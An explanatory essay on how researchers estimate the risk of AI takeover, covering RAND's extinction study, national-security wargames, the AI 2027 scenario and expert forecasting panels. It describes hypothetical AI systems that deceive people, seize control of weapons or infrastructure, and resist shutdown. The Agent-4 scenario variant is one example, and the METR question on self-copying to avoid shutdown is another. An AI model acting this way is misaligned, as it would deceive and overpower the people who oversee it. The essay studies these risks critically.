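None of the AI systems in these trials and incidents seems to have been trying to take control from people, so there is no direct evidence of how such an attempt would go. Researchers have instead worked through scenarios, run exercises and asked forecasters for probabilities. These methods can expose a missing step in someone's reasoning, but their results depend on what the participants already believe.

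### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 three researchers at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team's starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by examining how an AI system might use nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They considered only what AI could do, not whether it would try.

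Extinction is a very demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

According to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They did not rule out extinction from engineered diseases, but could not tell whether it was likely. They concluded that deliberate warming could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, which might disprove their hypothesis, but they were unsure what part AI would play.

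Vermeer writes that a system would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

The last of these is a serious obstacle. The team expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, after which the system would still have to find the survivors. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and would not happen by accident, but that someone could plausibly build a system with all four.

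This method suits testing the team's hypothesis, since a single convincing scenario would refute it. It is less suited to showing that AI is safe, because three people may have missed a route. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three threats.

### Taking control is easier than killing everyone

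The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. The Netherlands had nine million people in 1940, and it surrendered after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 of them, or about one in 8,000.

This ratio makes conquest look easier than it was. A German army was already in the Netherlands, and Dutch officials kept the administration running during the occupation. An AI system would need some equivalent of that army, as well as people or machines to carry out its orders.

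But the objection is right, and RAND's list supports it. A system trying to rule people would not need to aim for extinction, and it could rely on the people it ruled to maintain it. It would still need control over important physical systems and the ability to persuade and deceive. RAND's finding that extinction would be very difficult is therefore weak evidence that people would stay in control. If people lost control permanently, the system could also take as long as it needed to pursue any other goals.

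### Playing out a crisis

RAND has also run exercises about a system that is already out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario, each with different players acting as senior members of the US National Security Council. The players first heard about a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many players thought existing capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

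The designers had decided in advance that the agents would spread this far, so the players' pessimism is not evidence of how likely that is. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise to find gaps in American preparations, and it was useful for that. The incumbents had enormous resources but did not know whom to use them against, and players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Players also wanted backup communications and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, and thought the government had not done the work needed to produce such a plan.

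Other games let the players influence the ending. One is Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects the lessons its facilitators drew from 43 games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the games supported a widespread worry that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. Such games can show how a sensible player ends up taking risks because a rival might take them. They are weaker evidence of how often real leaders would do so, because the players face no real consequences.

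Starting assumptions can decide who wins a game, so the share of games that AI wins does not tell us the chance of an AI takeover. In one informal pair of games, the players changed which government was determined to prevent a catastrophe. When it was the United States, humans agreed to a pause and won easily. The AI systems won easily when it was China, which had less computing power and less international influence and so could not get the others to accept a treaty. AI won 50% of these two games, but that share would change if the group played either version again.

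In these exercises, someone also has to play the superintelligence, and a game master has to decide whether its plans work. A human player cannot use a strategy that no human could think of, which probably makes the AI side too weak. A game master who assumes that superhuman plans usually succeed would make it too strong. In both cases, the setup builds in an answer to whether the more capable system would win.

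### Why detailed stories are convincing

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They later added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, say its timing is roughly their mode, or most likely outcome, and that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. The most likely outcome can still be improbable. Seven is the most common total of two dice, but it comes up only one time in six. A story that specifies companies, dates and decisions has far more alternatives than there are totals of two dice.

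Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it. "An AI system takes control by first bribing a general" cannot be likelier than "an AI system takes control". But the longer version may feel likelier, because it explains how the outcome could happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the next year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, although the invasion was an extra condition.

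A scenario illustrates only one of many routes to loss of control, so the total danger may be much larger than the chance of any one scenario. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots 12 concrete scenarios from the literature by how severe and how lasting the loss of control would be. But if they could all fail to happen for the same reason, having 12 scenarios adds much less to the total danger than it seems to.

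Sceptics can also make an unfair demand. A reader who defended RAND asked its critics to name a strategy the team had missed. Anyone who answers has to give details, and a sceptic can then dismiss the answer because those details are unlikely to all come true.

Changing one assumption at a time is more useful, because it shows whether the ending depends on that assumption. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a company discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. With this and one other major change, events unfold very differently. The hopeful ending may therefore depend on a very capable system not resisting shutdown, and people disagree in large part about whether such a system would resist.

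### Two groups who hardly moved

People in the AI industry often summarise their fears as a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine this probability, and that some people count only literal extinction as doom while others include other outcomes too.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. To find out why such forecasts differ, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

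The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given extinction less than a 1% chance. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended most of them. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

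| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
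| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the public and political response to AI, so the small shift came partly from the news. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence about opinion in general. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

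The headline forecasts are also a poor measure of who would prevail. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. Permanent AI rule over eight billion prosperous people would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think a takeover was more likely to take a form outside this definition.

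The question about displacement is much more relevant here. It asked when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon that advantage would give AI power. The median sceptic expected people to remain the main force for another three and a half centuries, while the median concerned participant expected AI to displace them by 2045.

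Some sceptics explained the delay by saying that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that many tasks would still require people. Rosenberg and colleagues did not fully explain the delay, but they found a more general difference between the two groups. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans.

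One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that anyone predicting a break with history needs a longer argument, because the other side can simply point out that nothing similar has happened before. Another reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them.

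Nobody has a track record on questions like these. Most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI mathematics, but they could still be right about how hard it is to take power.

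### What later panels asked

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions in May and June 2026 covered deaths and damage rather than loss of control. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years.

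| Progress in AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are useful because they take the capability as given. At least half of the experts thought a catastrophe on this scale had no more than a 10% chance this century, even if AI matched the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. But the forecasts don't exactly measure the chance of an AI takeover, because they exclude takeovers that kill few people and might include catastrophes that people cause with AI.

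The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension shows that a government can restrict a leading system quickly, though it did not meet the panel's definition because the models had already been released.

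Experts' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is divided. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The institute's panel considered a milder event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, yet its median answers imply only about a 15% chance by 2031. Overlapping risks and different definitions may explain much of the gap. But people also tend to give a higher total probability when they judge an outcome in specific pieces, for the same reason that detailed scenarios persuade them.

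### Which evidence would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the 22 participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried and a no would reassure the concerned group, but the participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

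The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. For the sceptics, the most informative questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Questions about near-term economic effects and many advances in capability were less informative for both groups. Each group would also have learned a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds.

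The break-ins of 2026 only partly meet the sceptics' request for a real-world demonstration, because the systems involved do not seem to have been seeking power.
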